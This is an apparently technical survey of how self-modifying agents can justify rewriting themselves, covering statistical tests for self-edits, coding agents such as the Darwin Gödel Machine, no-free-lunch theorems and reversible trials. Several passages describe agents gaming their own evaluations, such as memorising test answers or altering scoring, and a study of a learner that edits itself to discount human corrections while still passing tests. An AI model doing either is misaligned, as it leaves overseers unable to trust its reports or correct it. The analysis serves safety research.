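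### Learning to trust oneself

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript that builds on Theorem 3, claims to weaken the assumption. It first shows that a failure of faith doesn't grow over the course of the proof. If the agent expects its later maximising to fall short of the best by at most ε, no rewrite can look to it more than ε better than its best alternative. In the delivery example ε is 1, which is also the most the program should give up to fix its route.

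In the manuscript's next case, an agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and sees what it earns each time. Under certain conditions on how the agent learns, the average shortfall tends to zero. It is much more believable that an agent learns this way than that it knows the value of its later choices from the start.

The first version of the manuscript's result still assumes that the agent's present choice gives no evidence about its other choices. The manuscript illustrates why with an example in which the payoff depends on a present act (X or Y) and a later act (L or R).

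| | Later act L | Later act R |
|---|---|---|
| Present act X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Present act Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

X is worth 0.1 more than Y whichever act comes later. But if an agent always chooses R after X and L after Y, then X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8. The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own later choice in place of the predictor's. Assuming that the choices are independent therefore excludes some of the cases that made people want a new decision theory. The manuscript offers two ways to drop the assumption. The agent can accept a weaker standard of optimality, or it can commit to exploring options that don't currently look best.

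Even if all this is correct, an agent whose average shortfall approaches zero may keep making mistakes forever. An agent that makes a mistake on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first 524,288 days, about one every 26,000 days, and its average number of mistakes per day keeps falling. If each mistake spoils one delivery, this hardly matters. But one of those mistakes could be a rewrite of the agent's decision procedure that makes every later delivery bad.

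Demski and colleagues expect that even the most realistic tiling theorems will have to limit self-modification for a related reason. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. For example, a successor that has worked well for 1,000 days may have a rule that ruins it on day 1,001. The problem arises whether a single rewrite determines infinitely many later responses or sets off an endless chain of further rewrites.

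An agent can learn more from a change that expires. If a new routing rule lapses after 30 days, the agent will have seen every choice the rule made, though perhaps not all of their effects, before it decides whether to renew the rule for another 30. This protects the agent only if the old procedure makes that decision, because a faulty new one might well renew itself.

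## Accepting or rejecting a change on test results

If an agent can't prove that a change will help, it can score the old and new procedures on a sample of cases and keep the new one if it does better. The agent doesn't need to understand how either procedure works. But a better score on the sample may be luck, and an agent that tests many changes will probably find many that score better only by chance.

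### What a sample of cases shows

Suppose that a procedure gets a score from 0 to 1 on each case. Its true score is its average over all the cases it could meet, and its measured score is its average over the n cases in the test. If the test cases are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, the two scores are probably close. By an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the chance that they differ by ε or more is at most

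2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 test cases, this limit is 5% when ε is about 0.043. So if a procedure scores 0.70 on these cases, the judge can be 95% confident that its true score is between about 0.66 and 0.74.

With 100 procedures, the chance that at least one measured score is off by more than the margin is at most the sum of the 100 separate chances. The judge can therefore keep the total to 5% by allowing each procedure 0.05%, which raises the margin to about 0.064. Since both scores being compared can be off, the new procedure has to lead by twice the margin, or about 0.13, for the judge to be 95% confident that it is better.

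| Procedures fixed in advance | Margin for each | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094 | 0.19 |

Adding procedures to the list only slightly increases the number of cases needed, but halving the margin quadruples it. With 100 procedures, a judge would need about 166,000 cases to be sure that a lead as small as 0.01 was real. The inequality may overstate the number needed, because it makes no assumption about how the scores are spread.

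### Candidates chosen after seeing the results

This calculation works only if somebody fixed the list of procedures before the test. A self-editing agent usually looks at its failures, writes a new version to deal with them and runs the same test again. In the extreme case, it adds a table of the right answers to all 1,000 test cases, so it scores 1 on the test but does no better than before on anything else.

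The agent can go wrong even if it never sees an individual answer. Suppose the right answers are "yes" or "no" at random, so that any procedure is right on half of new cases on average. The agent tests 100 procedures that guess. It keeps those that scored above half, reverses the answers of the rest, and builds a new procedure that gives the majority answer. Each of the 100 is now right on about 51.3% of the test cases by luck, and the majority is right on about 60%. The new procedure is still right on only half of new cases, so its test score is off by 0.10, well outside the margin of 0.064. With 1,000 guessing procedures, it would score about 79% on the test.

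The judge can limit the damage by telling the agent only whether each candidate passed. If the agent has a fixed method of proposing candidates, there are at most 1,023 different candidates it could propose across all possible results of ten rounds. Including the original procedure, the margin is 0.073 and the necessary lead is about 0.15. With 100 rounds, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ possible candidates, and the necessary lead rises to 0.38. Drawing 1,000 fresh cases for each round would keep the necessary lead at about 0.13, but would require 100,000 cases.

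### Everything the agent could become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, also consider everything the agent might have proposed. Their agent learns predictors, such as rules for recognising spam. It has a set of predictors available and uses the one that makes the fewest errors on its training cases. It can switch to a different set by editing itself. Their analysis depends on which sets the agent can reach, given its utility function and its rule for accepting edits.

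These sets are often infinite, so Wang and colleagues measure their *capacity* instead of counting their members. For yes-or-no predictors, they use a standard measure called VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a predictor to match every possible pattern of answers. For example, the set of all rules of the form "raise the alarm if the temperature is above k" has a capacity of 1. For a single reading, some of these rules raise the alarm and others don't, but for two different readings, no rule raises the alarm only at the lower one. An infinite set with low capacity behaves rather like a short list, because its predictors produce relatively few patterns of answers. On 1,000 different readings, these infinitely many rules produce only 1,001 patterns out of a possible 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

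The guarantee at stake is that some fixed number of training cases will be enough, whatever source the cases come from, for the agent to do nearly as well as the best predictor in its set. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of the sets the agent can reach. If the limit is K, the agent needs roughly

(K + ln(1/δ))/ε²

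cases to get within ε of the best predictor with probability 1 − δ, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For K = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 9,200. If there is no limit, then for any number of cases the agent can reach a set that needs more.

The first half of the theorem depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. An agent that considers only one predictor at a time always has a set with a capacity of 0. But if it can swap that predictor for any other after seeing the data, it is really choosing among all of them. Wang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that one family of limited capacity contains everything the agent can reach. They also assume that:

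- the cases are independent draws from a single source that doesn't change;
- the training cases are independent of the validation cases, which are a separate sample for testing edits;
- the agent changes only one aspect of itself, such as its set of predictors, while the others stay fixed.

An agent without the guarantee may still learn well. Large neural networks, for example, can often memorise their training data and still do well on new cases. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. This is plausible but doesn't follow from their theorem, which is about guarantees that hold for every possible source. Limited capacity isn't always enough for learning either. In another of their examples, a program that moves to a computer with a small fixed memory can no longer learn rules of the form "answer yes if the number is above k", because it can't store every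 possible k, although the capacity of these rules is still 1.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues recommend accepting an edit only if it passes two gates:

- *Validation.* On the validation cases, the new predictor's measured error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
- *Capacity.* The new set of predictors lies within a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here ε is a margin of error that probably holds for every predictor in the family at once, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth having. The 2ε term allows for errors in both measurements, so if the margin holds, each accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ.

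For example, if the family contains 100 predictors and there are 1,000 validation cases, ε is 0.064. With τ = 0.02, an edit that reduces the measured error from 0.30 to 0.20 fails, while one that reduces it to 0.15 just passes.

The capacity gate lets the agent reuse the validation cases, because ε covers the whole family, including candidates the agent chose after seeing earlier results. However, the judge must set the family, K, ε and τ without looking at the validation cases, or else use fresh ones. The validation gate also limits how many edits the agent can make. If the agent's error starts at 0.40 and the best predictor in the family has an error of 0.10, a τ of 0.02 allows at most 15 edits.

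Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that classifies points using a polynomial and can keep raising the polynomial's degree. In one variable, a polynomial of degree k has a capacity of k + 1, so a polynomial of degree 149 can fit 150 training points exactly. Raising the degree need not worsen the fit to the training cases, so a program that evaluates itself by that fit has no basis for stopping and eventually fits noise.

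The experiment uses degrees up to 30, with 150 training cases, 60 validation cases and 1,000 test cases, over five runs. The unrestrained program accepts any increase in capacity that doesn't raise its training error. It finishes with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a program that follows the two-gate rule. The two-gate program comes very close to the best possible result, because the experiment flips 35% of the labels at random and even the best predictor would be wrong about 35% of the time.

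This is good evidence that the rule can help, but not that the guarantee applied. With the constant they list, their formula gives an ε of about 0.075, but Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.175 for 60 cases even for a single predictor fixed in advance. Their cap on capacity was also 31, which a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable does not exceed. If the inputs were single numbers, any rejections therefore came from the validation gate. In a second experiment, the set of predictors stayed fixed and the program could train for up to 50,000 steps. Stopping it early kept the gap between its training and test errors smaller.

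The rule's main drawback is that it rejects many real improvements because they are too small to confirm. An agent can get around this by testing several small changes together, although one of them may then be harmful. Capacity is also hard to determine for agents more complicated than a polynomial. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking something that grows with it, such as the number of parameters in a neural network or the number of functions in a program's library. The guarantee holds only if this substitute is never lower than the true capacity, and nobody has a useful substitute like that for a program that can write arbitrary code.

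### Coding agents that keep what scores well

Several recent systems write arbitrary code for themselves and use benchmark scores instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine would need. In the best-known, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In the main experiment, it ran on a language model from 2024.

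The tests come from SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent must edit existing Python projects. Each new version first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two, it tries another 140. Any version that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Versions with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to become parents.

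After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. If the 81 procedures had been fixed in advance, the margin on 200 tasks would be about 14 percentage points, and a lead of 30 points, slightly more than twice the margin, would be just enough. But the agents were not fixed in advance, because each one depended on its parent's test results.

Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, suggest how much this can matter. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the whole benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent, which nobody had selected for its score, did about as well as before, while the best one dropped about 7 points. With only 50 tasks, a drop of that size could also be chance, but one would expect some drop in an agent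 selected for its high score. The best agent still scored more than twice as high as the first.

Tests on tasks the search never used are better evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 20.0%. On 200 tasks, that would be a difference of nine, which could easily be luck. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer language model, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5%. This shows that the improvements don't depend on one model, but the test used the same benchmark that guided the search.

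Some changes that lowered the score turned out to be useful. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A version of the system that always built on the latest working agent did worse overall, as did one in which the first agent made all the changes. The two-gate rule would have rejected the agents from rounds 4 and 56. That would be right for choosing which agent to use, but wrong for choosing which to develop further.

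### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the link is weak. On two benchmarks, the scores that earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how much an agent's line later improved. In a straight-line fit, correlations of that size account for about a fourteenth to a fifth of the variation.

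One proposal is to score an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally, the score would be the expected performance of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. The estimate used instead is the share of tests passed out of all those that members of the clade have taken so far. For example, if an agent has taken 50 tests and its descendants have taken 150, its estimated score is the share of those 200 tests that were passed.

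| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 45% |
| Agent B | 20 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 55% |

A search guided by present scores would favour A as the next parent, while one guided by clade scores would favour B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses the next parent partly at random, so it sometimes tries agents it has little evidence about. At the end, it selects an agent to return based on the agent's own results, not its clade's, and discounts those results if the agent has taken few tests.

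The clade estimates correlated with later improvement at 0.78 and 0.63. The best agent they led to solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks used, compared with 50% and 53.33% for two earlier methods, and the search took less than half the computing time of an earlier one. These percentages correspond to 34, 30 and 32 tasks out of 60. If the test had 60 tasks, the new method solved two more than the better earlier method, so the saving in time is more impressive than the score. With a stronger language model, the agent also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks.

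An agent without descendants has only its own results, so the clade score can't help decide whether to let it make its first change. Someone has to let it produce successors and see how they do. This is fairly safe if the successors run in isolation and are easy to delete, but not if they already control critical equipment such as a dam.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that someone who knew the ideal clade scores could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that the tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs takes no resources. These assumptions suit a search for a good coding agent, but not an agent that earns rewards or does damage while it is improving, because then a bad intermediate version matters even if its descendants are excellent.

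The Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to change next using a fixed procedure written by its designers. The later *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite this procedure too, partly so that the method can extend to tasks where skill at the task doesn't make an agent good at modifying itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the work on coding agents with what its title calls "comparative evolution". *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works from 2025 and 2026 on self-improving agents and the software around them.

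### What a judge may infer from a passed test

Suppose an agent reports that its new version scored 0.70 on 1,000 cases, while the old one scored 0.60. If the new version was the only candidate and the agent had not seen the cases, the lead is just large enough to conclude that the change is an improvement on cases of that kind. If it was the best of 100 versions fixed in advance, the lead is too small. If the agent wrote it after studying its results on those cases, the lead may be almost no evidence of improvement. In the last two situations, the judge can run both versions once on 1,000 fresh cases. A lead of about 0.09 is then needed to conclude that the change is an improvement, however the agent found the new version. The agent must not be able to see the fresh cases beforehand or alter the scoring.

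Even then, the conclusion is about average performance, which can hide rare but serious mistakes. If the new version makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 cases, the judge can be 95% confident only that it makes them less than about 0.3% of the time. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, up to about 30 of them could still be serious mistakes. If one serious mistake would outweigh all the gains, the judge needs many more cases or some other kind of evidence.

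A test of present performance can also miss damage to the agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. It still does its task well, and so passes its tests, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. They illustrate this with a small artificial study and don't claim to have shown it in systems in use.

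One recommendation is to test how an agent responds to correction as well as how it performs. For example, if a delivery program misreads addresses that include a flat number, the judge could correct its reading of twenty such addresses and then test it on others. A program that gets only those twenty right has memorised the corrections without learning from them, and the judge should be reluctant to accept the change that caused this.

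## What can be known about situations not yet met

A good test result supports a forecast about further cases from the same source as the test cases. But an agent that rewrites itself will probably meet other kinds of cases too, and the judge would like to know how it will do on those. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that picking whichever procedure performs best gives little guidance, because each way of defining good performance either leaves a very wide range of procedures acceptable or relies on assumptions that performance can't justify.

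### Four senses of good performance

A procedure performs well in a minimal sense if it avoids dominated strategies, which are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Paying a fee every night to switch back and forth between two procedures is an example. The usual arguments from sure losses show that an agent who avoids such strategies acts as if it were maximising expected utility for some prior and some utility function. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that these arguments don't show which prior this should be, or that the agent has to calculate with one. Suppose a delivery program is moving to a new city and can use a routing rule that is best on busy roads or one that is best on quiet roads. Each rule is best under some prior, so neither is dominated.

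An agent could even apply maximality to a set of priors, following any plan unless another plan is better according to every prior. A commenter asked whether such an agent would still avoid sure losses if it reconsidered its plan at every step. It might not. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain is somewhere from 40% to 60%, and it owns a ticket that pays £11 if it rains. It may swap this for a ticket that pays £10 if it stays dry, because at 40% the new ticket is worth £6 and the old one £4.40. It may then swap that for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, because at 60% the new ticket is worth £6 and the dry-weather ticket £4. It now has a ticket that pays £1 less than the original if it rains and no more if it doesn't. One of the authors agreed that the agent would also have to rule out plans that were dominated from its earlier standpoint. So even this modest requirement depends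 on when the agent compares plans.

Another commenter didn't know of anyone who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine how to act. The authors replied that people often argue for norms of rationality by showing that violators can suffer sure losses. That is true, but it doesn't quite address the commenter's point.

Learning procedures are often judged by whether their results approach the best possible as they gain experience. Clifton and DiGiovanni object to relying on this test for two reasons. The agent may never observe what it ultimately cares about, only something related to it. A permanent mistake may also prevent it from trying again.

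A long record of success is more persuasive, but an agent normally cares about past success only as evidence of future success. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that it is good evidence only if whatever produced the earlier results still operates. Going with one's gut may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick stocks, and a rough understanding of psychology explains why. The delivery program's new rule will probably save time in other cities if it worked by avoiding turns across oncoming traffic, but not if it worked because a particular bridge had opened. Even someone who forecasts from the record alone has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count, and that decision depends on a belief, perhaps a vague one, about what produced the results.

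That belief could rest on a further record, but the chain of records can't go on forever. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification must end in principles that we accept for reasons other than performance. A judge can often test a belief about a mechanism directly, for example by running the routing rule on a map without the bridge, but she can't test in advance whether the same mechanisms will operate in situations that nobody has met.

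People also judge procedures by whether they recommend acts that seem sensible, as in much of the dispute about blackmail and the bomb. Clifton and DiGiovanni find such arguments hard to understand from people who assess acts by their consequences, because for them an intuition is at most a clue about the consequences. This is a good reason not to treat intuitions as forecasts. It is less of a problem for someone like Parfit, who used intuitions to judge which acts are rational, not which procedures will do well.

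A commenter objected that "winning" is loose enough to include fitting the evidence and taking advice, so nobody needs any other principles. The reply was that this looseness was part of the original complaint. Someone who recommends deferring to experts because it tends to have good results is relying on the record of deference, and has to explain why that record will continue.

### When every continuation counts equally

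A small case proves that some further assumption is necessary. Suppose a program has answered many yes-or-no questions and has two left. Those two questions have four possible pairs of answers, and the table gives the number of mistakes that three predictors would make on each pair.

| Correct answers | Always "no" | "No", then repeat the first correct answer | "No", then reverse the first correct answer |
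|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four continuations have the same weight, every predictor averages one mistake in two guesses. Its first guess is right in two of the four continuations, whatever it guesses. After the first answer, two continuations remain, one for each possible second answer, so its second guess is right in one of them. This count is the same whatever the earlier answers were.

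Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. The computer scientist David Wolpert, who published the best-known ones in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, a judge is no more justified in keeping the procedure that scored best on validation cases than in keeping the one that scored worst. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), scientists' preference for validation tests must correspond to a bias towards a particular prior.

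Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that weighting all continuations equally amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. In their example, a learner has tasted six of the eight possible kinds of oatmeal and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are 256 ways to label the eight kinds as tasty or bland. If all 256 are equally likely and the first six kinds were bland, the chance that the seventh is bland is still one half. If the learner instead gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that every kind is bland and spreads the other 90% evenly over the 256 labellings, then after six bland kinds that hypothesis has a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/64), or about 88%. A learner who then predicts "bland" for the other two expects to be wrong about 6% of the time.

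Wolpert argued that a formal justification of an algorithm must show that the true distribution of situations favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he has given no good reason to suppose that learning situations are equally probable, or that they have probabilities at all. This seems right, since equal probabilities are also an assumption.

Any rule that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. But many standard methods also need a model, which expresses what the user assumes about the situation, and one can prove that they do well relative to that model. A judge of self-modification can likewise accept a weaker conclusion. She may be able to justify the claim that a new routing rule is better wherever rush hour is the main cause of delays, even if she can't justify the claim that it is better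 everywhere.

### Where the weights could come from

Suppose a change gains 2 in one kind of unfamiliar situation and loses 1 in the only other kind. If the first kind has probability p, the expected gain is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

so the change is worth making only if p is above 1/3. At 30% the agent should expect to lose 0.1, and at 40% it should expect to gain 0.2. Results on familiar cases may not help to choose between these two figures. The measure over future problems affects a theory's verdict on itself in a similar way.

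The principle of indifference gives equal weight to possibilities that the agent has no reason to distinguish. With two kinds of situation, one favourable and one harmful, p is 1/2 and the expected gain is 0.5. But if the agent divides the harmful kind into three by cause, the favourable kind is one of four, so p is 1/4 and the agent expects to lose 0.25. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that a uniform distribution is an objective starting point.

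Occam's razor gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. A precise version, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis, and halves the weight for each additional bit. The result depends on the programming language. If describing the favourable kind of situation takes three bits more than describing the harmful one, the weights are 1 to 8 and the agent should reject the change. In another language, the favourable description might be one bit shorter than the harmful one, so the weights are 2 to 1 and the agent should accept. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, has reservations about whether the approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor. The razor's past success cannot justify it either, because the hypothesis that it worked until today and will fail from tomorrow fits the same record.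 We would normally reject that hypothesis as needlessly complicated, but doing so relies on the razor we are trying to justify.

An agent could also use a range for p instead of a single number. If it thinks p is between 20% and 50%, the expected gain is between −0.4 and 0.5. The range represents its ignorance more accurately, but the agent then can't tell whether the change is worth making.

### Priors that experience never corrects

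In Solomonoff's approach, the choice of language matters little for prediction in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that changing the language alters the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. They then show that there is no similar guarantee for agents that act.

They study AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that gives some weight to every environment a computer program can describe and picks the acts with the highest expected reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose:

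1. Take any computable policy, such as one under which the agent never rewrites its own code.
2. Imagine a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it no reward ever again once it departs from it.
3. Give this punishing world 100 times as much weight as the agent's ordinary expectations.
4. As long as the agent follows the policy, both lead it to expect the same observations. Nothing it sees can therefore reduce the weight of the punishing world.
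5. Departing from the policy is worth at most 1/101 to the agent, or just under 0.01. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as its ordinary expectations promise it more than 0.01.

If the policy makes predictions that are right only a third of the time, AIXI does worse than a coin toss would and never finds this out.

Leike and Hutter also show that if every computable environment is possible, no policy is dominated. When a policy and a rival first choose differently, some possible environment rewards the policy's choice forever and gives the rival nothing from then on. The rival therefore can't do at least as well in every environment. This strengthens Clifton and DiGiovanni's first point, since with so many possible environments, a ban on dominated strategies rules out no policy.

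Leike and Hutter concede that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory account of a natural prior. One proposal is to allow only languages that are easy to translate into a reference language and back, but somebody then has to choose the reference language. Most priors in use may be much better than dogmatic ones, but a judge still can't certify an agent's prior merely by checking that it gives every possibility some weight, or by waiting for experience to correct it.

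### Guarantees that need no prior

Some guarantees hold in every possible world because they compare a procedure only with a list of rivals. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes this approach, known as prediction with expert advice. In each round, several methods make predictions and the agent uses them to make its own. The simplest rule, called follow the leader, is to copy the method with the best record, but it can fail badly. Suppose method A is right in odd rounds and method B in even rounds, and the agent copies B whenever they are tied. The agent is then wrong in every round, although each method is right half the time.

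Exponential weighting shifts the agent's trust more gradually. Each method starts with a weight of 1 and receives a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. The agent then multiplies its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. In each round, the agent picks a method at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and copies it. The guarantee follows in a few steps:

1. Let N be the number of methods and T the number of rounds. Let L be the agent's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best method.
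2. The combined weight of the methods starts at N. At the end it is at least e^(−ηL*), the weight of the best method alone.
3. If the agent's expected loss in a round is x, the combined weight is multiplied in that round by at most e^(−ηx + η²/8). This is another result of Hoeffding's.
4. Therefore e^(−ηL*) is at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), which means that L − L* is at most (ln N)/η + Tη/8.
5. This limit is lowest when η is √(8 ln N/T). The average regret per round is then at most √(ln N/(2T)).

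With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the average regret is at most about 0.034. A million methods would raise that bound only to 0.083. The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise, so the bound holds even if an opponent picks them to mislead the agent, as long as the opponent can't foresee the agent's random choices.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results like this to defend induction. He calls his approach meta-induction because the agent applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* presents the argument as a "best alternative" justification in the tradition of Hans Reichenbach, who thought we could justify induction by showing that it succeeds if any method does, without proving that it will work. Schurz first argues that some forms of meta-induction are approximately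 optimal among the available methods in any possible world. He then observes that ordinary induction has the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should rely on it now. He hopes to avoid circular reasoning because the first step doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past.

Wolpert responded that meta-induction favours a prior under which induction is likely to succeed. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that it isn't bound to any prior. In any case, meta-induction's guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged equally over all continuations, a meta-inductivist is wrong half the time, like any other agent, but it is unlikely to do much worse than the best method on its list in any single continuation. It may still do badly. If the best method is wrong 45% of the time, the guarantee allows the agent to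 be wrong up to 48.4% of the time.

### What the guarantees require

Exponential weighting needs feedback on every method in every round. An agent that tries one routing rule a day usually learns only how well that rule did. A version of exponential weighting handles this case, but its standard limit on average regret is higher, at √(2N ln N/T). With 10 methods, the limit is about 0.21 after 1,000 rounds and falls to 0.034 only after about 40,000. If the agent never observes the loss it cares about, no number of rounds is enough. For example, the delivery program may see how long each trip took but not whether its choices led customers to leave.

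The guarantee also assumes that the list of rivals stays the same. Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz's proposal needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods. An agent that writes new procedures for itself has such a pool. If it writes one after 900 rounds, a good score on those rounds is weak evidence that the procedure will do well later, because the agent had already seen them when it wrote the procedure.

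The agent could try to avoid this problem by listing every possible method at the start. Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this works in one respect, because it limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of any listed method. Suppose each method gives a probability for the next outcome, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent gives method i an initial weight of w(i) and averages the predictions, its total loss on any sequence exceeds that method's by at most −log w(i). For a method with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. The prior determines the size of this bound for each method, but it doesn't have to be accurate for the bound to hold.

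However, an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computer program could average over *all* computable methods in this way. For any program that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the program's prediction and choose a next digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The program then loses at least one bit every round. A second program could predict the same sequence perfectly by running the first and applying the same rule. So whatever methods an agent takes into account, there is a world in which some method it hasn't allowed for would do far better.

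Regret calculations score an alternative method on the situations the agent actually faced. They don't account for the different situations it might have faced if it had followed that method from the start. If one bad choice can spoil all the later rounds, the agent can have low regret in this sense and still be far worse off than it could have been.

### Two doors

Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first act sends it either to "heaven", where it gets a reward of 1 at every step, or to "hell", where it always gets 0. Suppose there are two doors, and the agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in.

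| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 at every step | 0 at every step |
| Right door | 0 at every step | 1 at every step |

If the agent takes the left door with probability q, its expected regret per step is 1 − q in World 1 and q in World 2. These add up to 1, so the expected regret is at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds, regardless of the agent's ability or lifespan. If the agent could go back and try the other door, a wrong choice would add only one step of regret, or an average of 0.001 per step over 1,000 steps. A rewrite that stops the agent from ever rewriting itself again is like going through a door that locks behind it, because the agent can't undo either choice.

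Since low regret is impossible in such cases, theorists have tried a weaker standard. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does about as well as it can *from where it is*. An agent in hell meets this standard, because no action there would do better. The strong version requires the shortfall itself, not just its average, to go to zero. Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later showed that an agent can achieve it if there is a limit to how far ahead it effectively looks.

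Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how dangerous this achievement is. Roughly, their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a number of times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
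3. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, unless it already expects nearly the maximum. It must therefore try everything again and again.
4. If one of these things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. As the number of tries grows, the chance goes to zero.

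The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as being incapacitated. They assume that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

An agent that maximises expected reward can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, one button always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there's a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second button once at the start and then acting on the result is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for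 never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so it stops. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. But whether an agent stops in time depends on its prior, which might keep it from jumping off cliffs or, if dogmatic, from ever trying anything new.

### Making do without a forecast

The most useful response is to make changes reversible. Suppose the change described earlier gains 2 a day or loses 1 a day for the next 100 days, depending on which kind of situation the agent is in, and that five days of use will reveal which. Let p be the probability that the change helps. Making the change permanently has an expected value of 100 × (3p − 1), which is −40 if p is 20%. If the agent instead tries the change for five days and keeps it only if it helps, the expected value is 200p − 5(1 − p), which is 36 for the same p. The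 judge needs to know much less about p to approve the trial, because it is worthwhile whenever p is above about 2.4%, whereas the permanent change needs a p above a third.

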